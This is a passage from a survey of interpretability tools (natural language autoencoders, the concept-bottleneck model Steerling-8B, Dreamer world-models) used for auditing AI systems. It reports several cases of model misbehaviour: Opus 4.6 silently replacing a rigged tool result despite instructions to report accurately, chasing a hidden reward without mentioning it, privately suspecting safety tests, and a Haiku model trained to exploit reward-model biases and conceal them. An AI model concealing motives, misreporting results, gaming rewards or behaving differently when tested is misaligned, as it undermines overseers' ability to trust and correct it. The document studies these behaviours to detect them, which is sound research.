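The LatentQA decoder learned from questions with known answers. Nobody has a correct description of an arbitrary activation, so an NLA needs another source of feedback. It uses a second model, the reconstructor, which tries to rebuild the activation from the description. A description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

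Both models start as copies of the target model. Write h for the activation, z for the description and R(z) for the reconstructor's estimate of h. Training minimises

L = E[ |h − R(z)|² ]

where the average E covers many activations and the descriptions that the verbaliser writes for each. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

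FVE = 1 − L / E[ |h − h̄|² ]

Here h̄ is the average activation. If guessing h̄ every time gives an average error of 0.5, and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect copy would score 1, and the NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The reconstructor keeps only the target model's layers up to the one that produced h. It processes the description inside a fixed prompt, and the researchers take its activation at the last token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a network's state after processing a description differs from its state after processing the original text. A learned linear map with an added constant converts the first into the second.

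Training the reconstructor is ordinary regression, because the target activation h is known. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning, because its output is a sequence of sampled words. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and each description z gets the reward −|h − R(z)|². Training then makes the descriptions with higher rewards more likely.

### Why training starts with summaries

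The loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even to be in English. The two models could learn a code that no person can read.

Plain copies of the target model are also a poor starting point, because an untrained verbaliser writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write this summary from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The reinforcement learning that follows penalises the verbaliser for moving too far from its warm-started version.

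In early runs without a warm start, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. To check for subtler codes, the researchers rewrote finished descriptions and measured the FVE again. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered it only slightly, so the reconstructor relies mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words. A verbaliser could also raise the FVE by copying out the original text. The descriptions sometimes quote it, but they are limited to fewer than 500 tokens, too few to copy a full training text.

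The warm start also brings in Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking. Independent researchers tested how much these guesses matter by training NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with altered summaries. When every summary ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 iterations, because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. In another test, Claude filled the summaries with false statements. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, close to a normal NLA's 0.70, even though only 0.7% of its claims about the text were plausible. The normal NLA's share of plausible claims was also low, at 7.6%.

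A false description can still identify an activation, so the FVE can't be used to measure whether descriptions are true. Claude's false summaries usually quoted the last word correctly, and the falsehoods may have varied with the text in ways the reconstructor could learn. Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a very similar method, found that descriptions could be matched to the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev took this as a sign that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good, and linear probes classified the same activations better.

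### Replies in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the most obvious cue in the user's message, the word "vodka". When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

The same pattern appeared in five conversations, each with a different language. The descriptions repeatedly named the language the model was about to use and hardly ever named any other foreign language, so the pattern was not just a habit of the verbaliser. The model seemed fixated on working out the user's "real" native language.

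This suggested that somebody might have translated the prompts in a set of training examples into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to search English text for faint signs of another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found training data that matched this description. Retraining the model without those examples would be a stricter test, but the find is good evidence because the NLA had led the researchers to a possible cause they could check outside the model. They doubt that they would have thought of a question for an activation oracle that led to the same discovery.

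### 491 or 492

In another test, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different answer. Its system prompt included an instruction to report results accurately and a statement that the user couldn't see the tool's output.

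The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the problem, then used that answer instead of the tool's. At the token where the model gave its answer, the descriptions also mentioned deception and something being incorrect. They didn't mention either at earlier tokens, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

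The researchers checked the account with an attribution graph, which uses derivatives to estimate how much each sparse-autoencoder feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active on the original problem. When the model wrote its answer, this feature outweighed the one for numbers ending in 92, which came from the tool's result. The graph confirms where the 491 came from, but the claim that the model regarded its answer as deceptive still depends on the NLA.

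### Steering by editing the description

The reconstructor turns text into an activation, so it can also be used for set queries. A researcher takes the verbaliser's description z, edits it to get z′, and passes both through the reconstructor. The difference between the results is a steering vector:

Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

The researcher then adds it to the target model's activation:

h′ = h + α|h| Δ/|Δ|

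The scaling is the same as for an activation oracle's input, so α sets the size of the change as a fraction of the activation's length. Taking the difference also cancels much of the reconstructor's error if that error is roughly the same for both descriptions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and steered at the line break only. With strong enough steering, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house".

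The steering succeeded only about half the time and sometimes produced odd results, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan. The choice of layer therefore seems to explain at least some of the failures.

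The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the vector might simply have made the model more likely to say it. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that gave a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always replied with an even number such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. The NLA's descriptions showed that the model had registered the reward and suspected a test.

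The researchers edited descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula so that even numbers earned a penalty instead of a reward. They averaged the vectors from five edited descriptions and steered at that one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than with a random vector of the same kind. The edited descriptions contained no instruction to prefer odd numbers, so the model had to combine the new premise with the request, as it should for a "what if" query. However, the original behaviour is fragile. It depends on the size of the reward and on sampling settings, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

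Steering with a short label may not work as well. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave a reconstructor brief labels for sparse-autoencoder features, and the resulting vectors almost never resembled the features' own directions. They describe their experiments as very informal. The result would make sense, since reconstructors are trained on full descriptions and a short label leaves most of the activation unspecified.

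### Suspecting a test without saying so

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to do so, and its written reasoning didn't mention suspecting a test. But the NLA's description included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

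To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and generated a description for each. A grader model marked the transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions indicated that the model recognised a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives some of the individual figures: 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% on ordinary conversations whose users had agreed to share them.

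A transcript is flagged if the grader flags any one of its 50 descriptions, so the grader's mistakes add up. If it wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, it would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. This makes the comparison with real use important. Among 50 coding sessions from inside Anthropic, the method flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

The researchers could not observe the model's beliefs directly, so they changed conditions that should affect its suspicion that it is being tested and checked whether the measurement moved in the expected direction. They first made a steering vector from a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched prompt without that statement. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards this concept raised the measured awareness and steering away lowered it. This shows that the NLA can detect the concept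 when it is present, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary transcripts, because the researchers had put the concept into the activations themselves.

In the other check, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests, without any direct edits to the activations. For example, a multiple-choice question about an unknown compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

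These results support using the measurement to compare tests, but not reading 26% as the probability that the model thinks it is in a test, or as the exact share of problems on which it does. On the blackmail test, the NLA descriptions showed less awareness than the model openly expressed. The model stated its suspicion in a small part of a very long response, so a sample of 50 random tokens could easily miss it. But even tokens next to the stated suspicion had descriptions that didn't mention it, and the researchers can't explain why.

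Asking the model a follow-up question might also reveal its suspicion, but the model may form the suspicion only when asked, or may not answer honestly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect the verbaliser to make fewer inferences of its own, because it receives only a single activation.

### Finding a hidden motive

The researchers also gave NLAs to an automated auditor, which examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. They first trained it on synthetic documents about a made-up Oxford study, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and to conceal this.

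The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and use tools. It succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited flaws in reward models. Noticing a habit, such as the chocolate, did not count as success. Anthropic reports that the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and no access to the training data, and less than 3% of the time without an NLA, even with other interpretability tools.

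Those tools included a sparse autoencoder trained only on general text, as the NLA was. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias. In successful runs, the NLA connected the two in a sentence, describing the chocolate as an instance of a known reward-model bias.

The NLA's training texts didn't mention the Oxford study, but the researchers had built the NLA from a copy of the model they were auditing, and this copy had been trained on the documents. The verbaliser may therefore have supplied some of the explanation from its own memory, as activation oracles did when researchers asked them about censored topics. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLA training brings out the model's latent knowledge. This matters little to an auditor who only wants to find the motive, but it makes the result weaker evidence that a particular activation contained the motive.

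The NLA also didn't help the auditor find more of the odd habits. When the auditor could search the corpus that contained the synthetic documents, it often found those documents almost immediately, and the NLA was no further help. The choice of layer also mattered, since an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

### What a description adds to the text

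Most of the paper's other tests cover facts that a capable model could get from the original text, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. They use these tests to compare NLAs with each other. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) looked for cases where the descriptions provide more than the text does.

Qwen3-8B had to estimate the age group of a blog's author, the period in which someone wrote a prose passage, and the native language of a student writing in English. It received either the text or NLA descriptions of four to eight activations from the text. For almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions. Its activations evidently encode this information while it predicts text, but it doesn't use the information well when answering as an assistant. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate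 than Qwen from the text alone, so there is less room for an NLA to improve a stronger model's accuracy on these particular questions.

Another test measured whether an NLA could identify why a model had made a mistake. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice examples in which a black square marked the right option, then answered a question in which the square marked a wrong one. When Qwen answered wrongly, the NLA had to show whether the square was the cause, which the researchers determined by removing the square and asking again. Scores stopped improving early in training, and none of the researchers' changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. They also cite a finding that NLAs and several similar tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would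 change the model's behaviour. Changing the prompt and running the model again is a safer way to answer such questions.

### False details

In the rabbit example, the NLA's output included lines of verse that were not in the prompt, such as one about wearing a white jacket. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined such confabulations in the Opus 4.6 NLA by having Claude Haiku 4.5 compare each claim with the original text. General claims were right more often than specific ones. About 64% of claims about the theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about finer details. The false claims were usually related to the subject. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

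As rules of thumb, the researchers read descriptions for themes rather than relying on single facts, and they trust a claim more if it recurs in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. They also tried deleting one claim at a time and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true.

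Nobody can check a claim about the model's reasoning against the text in this way. An NLA explanation that includes a white jacket missing from the text could also include a suspicion the model never had, so the audit cases needed attribution graphs or training data as well.

The released NLAs for open models are less reliable. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had one language model choose the true continuation of a text from ten candidates, using only the NLA's description. A second model compared each claim in the description with the text before the continuation.

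| NLA for | True continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The descriptions are thus very informative even though the text doesn't support most of their claims. One passage gave the real name of the singer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description was right that the text was about someone's real name, but it gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The second column may overstate the problem a little, because a claim can lack support in the text and still describe something the model represents.

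None of the three studies found that better reconstruction made descriptions more truthful. Lek and colleagues found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved, in all three models they repeated the training on. In the independent study of altered summaries, plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6%. In Anthropic's own runs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

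### Reducing false claims

One cause may be that the loss doesn't reward some true information. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with an activation that could point in any of four directions: up, down, left or right. The description "left or right" rules out half the possibilities. But the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the reconstructor's best prediction is no closer than before and the verbaliser gets no reward.

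An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the words "left or right" rule out "up", so the verbaliser is rewarded for them. On three open models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth of false claims. Its reward still depends on predicting the activation, not on whether the description agrees with the text, so it can also reward unsupported wording.

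After normal training, Bazzani and Mossing added a short phase of 50 iterations in which a language model rewarded claims that the text confirmed and penalised those that it contradicted. Accuracy improved substantially, and the only clear drawback was that the NLA became less sensitive to concepts planted by steering. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The reward covers only claims checkable against the text, so it is unclear whether claims about reasoning become more accurate too.

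In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), Zhao, He and colleagues use a method called AVPO to train a model to reconstruct a short source text from its last activation, without seeing any question. A separate model then answers questions from the reconstruction alone. If an answer is wrong, a person can check whether the reconstruction lacked the necessary information. To improve the reconstructions, the researchers sample eight for each activation, score them, and train the model to prefer the better ones. The score depends on how well another model can answer questions from the reconstruction, and on how many names and numbers match the original.

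Zhao and colleagues tested AVPO on one-sentence summaries of patient notes. It invented a patient's name in 10% of cases, whereas an activation oracle and two other question-answering verbalisers did so in 87–99%. It mostly avoids false names by leaving names out, and it recovered the right name in only 3% of cases, compared with 1–9% for the others. It was better at identifying the general purpose of harmful requests, scoring 0.77 out of 1 against 0.66 for the best alternative. The study didn't compare AVPO with an NLA. Because AVPO is aimed only at text inversion, it suits questions about which parts of a text an activation preserves, but it is a poor choice for finding a suspicion that the text never mentions.

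### Describing the difference between two models

Karvonen and colleagues gave their oracle the difference between two models' activations to find out what fine-tuning had changed. NLAs are trained only on whole activations, so it was unclear whether an NLA's description of a difference would be meaningful.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested this with word analogies. The activation for "king", minus "man" plus "woman", should be close to the one for "queen". Across 30,176 such combinations and four open models, the descriptions contained the expected word 80–87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

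An NLA trained on the original model also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions, and accuracy dropped markedly only for Llama-3.3-70B. Auditors can therefore often avoid training a new NLA for each fine-tuned model. However, the original NLA failed on a version of Qwen that had extensive further training on code.

The main test used models that conceal a secret word, as in the Taboo experiments with activation oracles. The researchers gave them unrelated prompts, and the NLA's descriptions of the differences named the word for most of the models. The best positions were usually in the standard text that precedes the user's message in every conversation, so an auditor may not need to design a prompt or have the model write anything. The NLA also produced false alarms, often mentioning "book" and "song" whatever the secret was. Comparing the descriptions with those for other fine-tuned models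 helps to catch these.

NLAs did less well at identifying a broad change in behaviour. Three models had learned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. An auditor using the NLA's descriptions scored 2.67 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. It scored 3.18 with an activation oracle, 3.55 with a specialised method for comparing models, and 1.80 when it could only prompt the models. The NLA's descriptions tend to start with the genre of the text, such as a blog article, and mention the subject in passing, so the auditor often overlooked the subject.

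Further training on differences helped Qwen2.5-7B more than Gemma-3-12B. Blasi Núñez and colleagues added a reward for naming the right word. On secret words left out of this training, the share of descriptions that named the word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen and from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma.

NLAs can also serve as a starting point for activation oracles, as Bauer and colleagues had hoped. NLA verbalisers that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained to answer questions did better than oracles with no earlier training in reading activations. Oracles that started from a simple form of context prediction often did about as well with less computation.

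### Cost and access

Training an NLA means training two language models together. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 and took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each, or 576 GPU-hours, not counting the warm start. More training isn't always better for an auditor. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their test scores improved during the first 100 iterations, but some then fell while reconstruction continued to improve.

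Running the verbaliser also takes a lot of compute. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts, so auditors have to choose which parts to examine.

Bazzani and Mossing need fewer NLA descriptions because they average the activations over a stretch of text and describe the average once. This works if the information is present throughout the stretch. When Qwen had made up a fact because a tool was broken, averaging made the NLA more likely to reveal the invention, until the stretch became longer than the invented passage. But a secret word that showed up mainly at the start of a reply became harder to find as the stretch grew.

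Anthropic has released its training code and NLAs for several open models. Anyone can try the ones for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B in a browser on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring language model internals. Lin and Chanin, who announced the service on Neuronpedia, also offer an API, with a default limit of 120 requests an hour and up to 16 tokens per request.

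## Building the interface in during training

Probes, lenses and verbalisers all start from a finished model whose training did nothing to make its activations readable. The alternative is to train a model so that people can query its internal state. Ruthenis's later plan for a separate symbolic world-model takes this approach, and two less ambitious versions already exist. One is a language model that builds each prediction out of named concepts, which should help with read and set queries. The other comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Some of these agents include a network that predicts the effects of actions, which makes roll-forward queries straightforward.

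### Predictions made of named concepts

A concept-bottleneck model estimates which concepts from a list apply to its input, then makes its prediction from those estimates. The company Guide Labs applied this design to Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest public language model that is interpretable by design. Most of the evidence about it comes from its developers' own paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026).

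An ordinary model's score for a token y is h·W_y, where h is the final activation and W_y is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

The first sum covers more than 33,000 named concepts. Each has a direction Kᵢ and a strength kᵢ between 0 and 1, which a small network calculates from h. The second sum covers about three times as many concepts that the model learns without labels, and ε is whatever is left over. The token's score then splits in the same way:

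h·W_y = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y

Suppose the model is about to write "lion". If "Wildlife" has a strength of 0.9 and its direction has a dot product of 2 with the row for "lion", it contributes 1.8 to the score. If the unnamed concepts add 0.7 and the leftover adds 0.5, the total is 3.0. Removing "Wildlife" at this last step, with everything else fixed, would lower the score to exactly 1.2, an effect that a probe does not quantify.

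To create the labels, Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag 44 million passages and grouped the tags into concepts. They then trained a smaller model to mark those concepts in about 11 billion passages. A label shows that a concept appears somewhere in a passage, but not at which token, so training combines the strengths at the different tokens:

P(concept appears) = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₙ)

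If two tokens have a strength of 0.5 and the rest have 0, the result is 0.75. Training pushes this result towards 1 for the concepts on the passage's label and towards 0 for the others. The unnamed concepts learn to rebuild the part of h that the named ones miss, and are penalized for overlapping with them.

Unlike the other models, Steerling-8B also generates text by filling in a block of 64 masked tokens one at a time, starting wherever it is most confident. Because it sees masked text throughout training, it learns to treat a mask as a position with no information. Researchers can therefore estimate how much a word in the prompt matters by comparing it with a mask, without giving the model unfamiliar input.

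### Reading and changing a concept

Guide Labs' chat interface, Clarity, has a panel that lists the concepts behind each stretch of a reply. In the company's demonstration, a user asks about the fauna of Africa, and the panel shows concepts such as wildlife. The user then searches for "marine", picks "Marine Sea Life" and amplifies it, and the new answer covers fish. The lists stay fairly short because the final version of the model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token.

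Amplifying a concept is ordinary steering, applied from a chosen layer onwards, except that the direction is one of the model's weights, not an estimate from examples. One might therefore expect it to work better.

When Madsen and colleagues first tested steering, after the model's main training run, it made the text noticeably worse, and about a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. The model had used these directions just before its output but had never been trained with them added to its earlier layers. The researchers therefore added short training phases in which they injected a concept and rewarded the model for activating that concept in the bottleneck and for giving more probability to words associated with it.

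They compared two training runs that differed only in the extra phases, using a score from 0 to 2 that combines the presence of the concept with the quality of the text. The extra phases raised the score from 1.088 to 1.189 and left general benchmark results almost unchanged. The final base model scored 1.148, while describing the concept in a prompt had scored 1.156 on the earlier version. Steering made the concept more prominent than the prompt did, but the text was of lower quality.

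This training also makes steered answers harder to use as evidence. If the model has learned to write words about the sea whenever someone injects "Marine Sea Life", a reply about fish shows that the training worked but gives little evidence of what the model would infer if the conversation really were about the sea.

To suppress a concept, the researchers now lower only the scores of words aligned with the concept's direction. Subtracting the direction also raises the scores of words that point the opposite way. When they suppressed a concept for academic and commercial publishing by subtraction, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely.

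### What it costs

Madsen and colleagues claim that this design costs little in capability, and that the cost does not grow with scale. They trained small models with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of compute, and found only small shifts in how performance improved with more compute. They also compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size that had used roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute. These are some of the scores before instruction training, in percent:

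| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

The company describes this as within about 10% of the comparison models on average. The gap is wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averages 33.6% on six tests and Llama 3 8B averages 55.4%. Some of this gap probably comes from training with less compute and on data with little mathematics or code. To separate these causes from any effect of the concept module, someone would need to train an otherwise identical 8-billion-weight model without the module.

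In one of the smaller experiments, the researchers tried dropping the leftover ε, which would force every prediction through the concepts. The model lost so much capability that they kept ε.

### A test on medical triage

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) independently tested whether changing Steerling-8B's concepts could correct its mistakes. The model had to recognise patients who needed urgent attention, and it missed 85 of 132 hazardous cases written by a physician. For each type of hazard, the researchers replaced the strengths of the 20 concepts most associated with it with fixed values.

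The best setting, which turned the hazard concepts off, fixed 17 of the 85 misses but broke 25 of the 47 correct answers. If those concepts were helping the model detect danger, it is hard to explain why turning them off worked best. Turning off randomly chosen concepts fixed 26 misses and broke 29 correct answers, which was not a statistically significant difference from the best setting.

Basu and colleagues attribute the failure to sparsity, since 99.92% of the concept strengths were below 0.01. But that leaves about 27 of the 33,732 named concepts above that level, which is normal for a design that uses at most 32 of them. Chance may explain more of the result. The researchers sampled the original answers with some randomness, and the model initially flagged only 36% of these hazards. If the second answer to each case had been unrelated to the first, about 30 misses would have become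 correct and about 30 correct answers would have become misses, close to what happened with the random concepts.

The test also used a different intervention from the one in the company's August report. It overrode concepts at the bottleneck, after the model's layers had finished processing the token. That can change the next word, but not the processing of the patient's case that the layers have already done for that word. The company's method adds the direction earlier, so later layers can respond to it. Basu and colleagues tested one task and did not specify the model version. Their result is a good reason to doubt bottleneck overrides, but it doesn't settle whether the newer method could correct such errors.

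The bottleneck's position also affects read queries. The concept module reads the activation at the point where the model selects its output words, so it may reflect the coming text more than the world-model. Its labels describe the subject, tone and similar properties of passages. For the story about Greg and Laura, the module might show nursing and physics but, like the J-lens, not who does which job. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable. The layers that set each concept's strength are as opaque as those of any other language model.

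### Leaks and labels

Information can bypass the named concepts in several ways, the simplest being through ε. Because ε is defined as the remainder, the three parts always add up to the original activation, so the split on its own removes nothing. Training discourages reliance on ε by randomly dropping it, at first 10% of the time and later 30%. The concepts accounted for about 88% of the total size of the contributions to a token's score in the final base model, and 89% after instruction training. But these figures include the unnamed concepts, so they don't show how much of a prediction the named ones explain. The measured overlap between the named and unnamed groups fell in the stage before instruction training, then rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during it.

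A named concept can also carry extra information. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The arithmetic would still correctly show how much that concept changed the score, but a person reading "sports" would misunderstand why. To limit this, the researchers often replaced the model's own concept strengths with the correct labels during training, so that later steps could not depend on any extra information in them. They phased this out by the end of training, since no labels are available when people use the model.

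Guide Labs' own demonstration shows how hard it can be to predict a concept's effect from its name. When asked to describe a computer scientist, the model wrote about a man. Suppressing the concept "Person-Role Nouns" made the description gender-neutral, though the name doesn't refer to gender.

The company replies that it tested the names by showing people the words most typical of a concept and asking them to rate possible names from 1 to 5, without knowing where each name came from. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72. These ratings support the concept list, but they are based on words from the labelled text, not on what the trained model does with each concept. In a test of the trained model, Steerling-8B, a language model judged whether the words each concept promotes match its name, and the average score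 was 3.77 out of 5. Most names are therefore roughly right, which is enough for browsing but not for relying on a single concept in an audit.

When the concept list is fixed before training, a developer can retrain the model and still look for "Wildlife" in the same place, although its exact meaning may have shifted. Features learned after training don't offer this advantage, because sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features, and two equally accurate models can work differently inside.

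### Imagined rollouts

In reinforcement learning, "world-model" has a narrower meaning. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) defines it as a model of P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), the probability of each possible next state given the current state and an action. Computing these probabilities is a roll-forward query. To look further ahead, one feeds the predicted state back in with another action.

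Dreamer is the best-known line of agents built around such a model. It does not predict directly from one camera image to the next. As *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) explains for the third version, DreamerV3, it compresses each image into a latent state z, a much smaller learned code, and keeps a running memory m of what has happened:

mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

When an image is available, an encoder computes the latent state zₜ from the image and the memory. A second network, the dynamics predictor, predicts zₜ from the memory alone. Other networks use the memory and zₜ to predict the image, the reward, and whether the episode continues. Training compares these predictions with what really happened.

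In an imagined rollout, the model receives an image only at the first step and uses its own guesses after that. Suppose a robot has to switch on a lamp, and the latent state is two numbers: how many steps the robot is from the switch, and whether the lamp is on (1) or off (0). The encoder maps the first image to (2, 0). Someone then asks what will happen if the robot moves twice and presses the switch.

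| Imagined action | Predicted state | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Move | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Move | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Press | (0, 1) | 1 |

If the robot starts again from (2, 0) but the order changes to press, move, move, the predicted states are (2, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the lamp stays off. Comparing the two rollouts answers a "what if" question without moving the robot. In a real Dreamer model, the latent state is partly random, so each rollout shows one possible future. If the lamp came on in seven of ten rollouts, the model's probability for that outcome would be about 70%.

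*DREAMSTEER* (2026) reports that a different latent world-model, given a single camera frame and a planned series of movements, predicted that a light would turn on or off when the robot toggled its switch. A decoder turned the predicted latent states back into pictures, so the researchers could see the prediction.

According to *MuDreamer* (2024), the networks that a Dreamer agent uses to choose actions and estimate future reward also learn entirely from sequences that the world-model predicts. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, contrasts Dreamer, which uses imagined sequences to train its policy, with its predecessor PlaNet, which used the model to plan its actions. A rollout from a Dreamer agent therefore shows what its world-model predicts, but the agent may act on a habit learned from many earlier rollouts, without imagining the future before each move.

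Each predicted state becomes the input to the next prediction, so errors can build up. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, which can simulate the video game Minecraft fast enough for a person to play inside the simulation. The simulation stays consistent only within a context of 9.6 seconds, compared with 0.8 to 1.6 seconds for earlier models of the same game. These predictions are easy to check, though, because a researcher can carry out the same actions in the real game and compare the result with the prediction. Researchers can rarely check a verbaliser's account of a model's reasoning this way.

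### When the state itself is opaque

The two-number state in the example was readable because it was designed to be. Dreamer learns its latent states, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone which part represents the lamp, just as with a language model's activations.

The usual way to read the model's states is to decode them into pictures. That works for a lamp, but a picture can't show whether the model represents another player as hostile or a door as locked. The decoder is also a neural network, so it could add plausible details that aren't in the state, much as a verbaliser does. Some designs, such as MuDreamer, learn the world-model without reconstructing images, so they don't produce pictures to inspect. The reward prediction also gives information about the state, but it is only one number.

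For anything else, researchers still have to probe and edit activations, though they know where to look because state, dynamics and reward are separated. WorldModelLens, a tooling proposal from June 2026, defines a common interface for such models so researchers would not have to write new tools for each one. *RolloutFaith* (2026) is about auditing edits to a visual world-model's internal state that persist during a rollout. Such an audit combines a set query with a roll-forward query.

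Language models have partial equivalents. The text-environment models described earlier write out each next state in words, which makes every step readable. Training a network to predict its own next internal state, as in the taxi experiments, gave it a more coherent map. But both approaches were tested in settings with clear states and actions. An ordinary conversation has no agreed list of either, and no reward or camera image to check a prediction against.

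### Why most models are not built this way

Neither design works on an existing chatbot, because both have to be in place during training. The language models that most people use are ordinary transformers, and Steerling-8B is far less capable than the best of them.

Madsen and colleagues reply that their concept module would make up less than 1% of the weights of a frontier-sized model, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. They also say that developers could add such constraints during fine-tuning, with weaker guarantees. But a developer would also have to label the training data with concepts and accept an uncertain loss of capability before knowing whether the named concepts would be useful for the questions that matter. The main training run for Steerling-8B took about 161,000 GPU-hours, and its developers discovered only afterwards that steering didn't work reliably.

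## Ease of use compared

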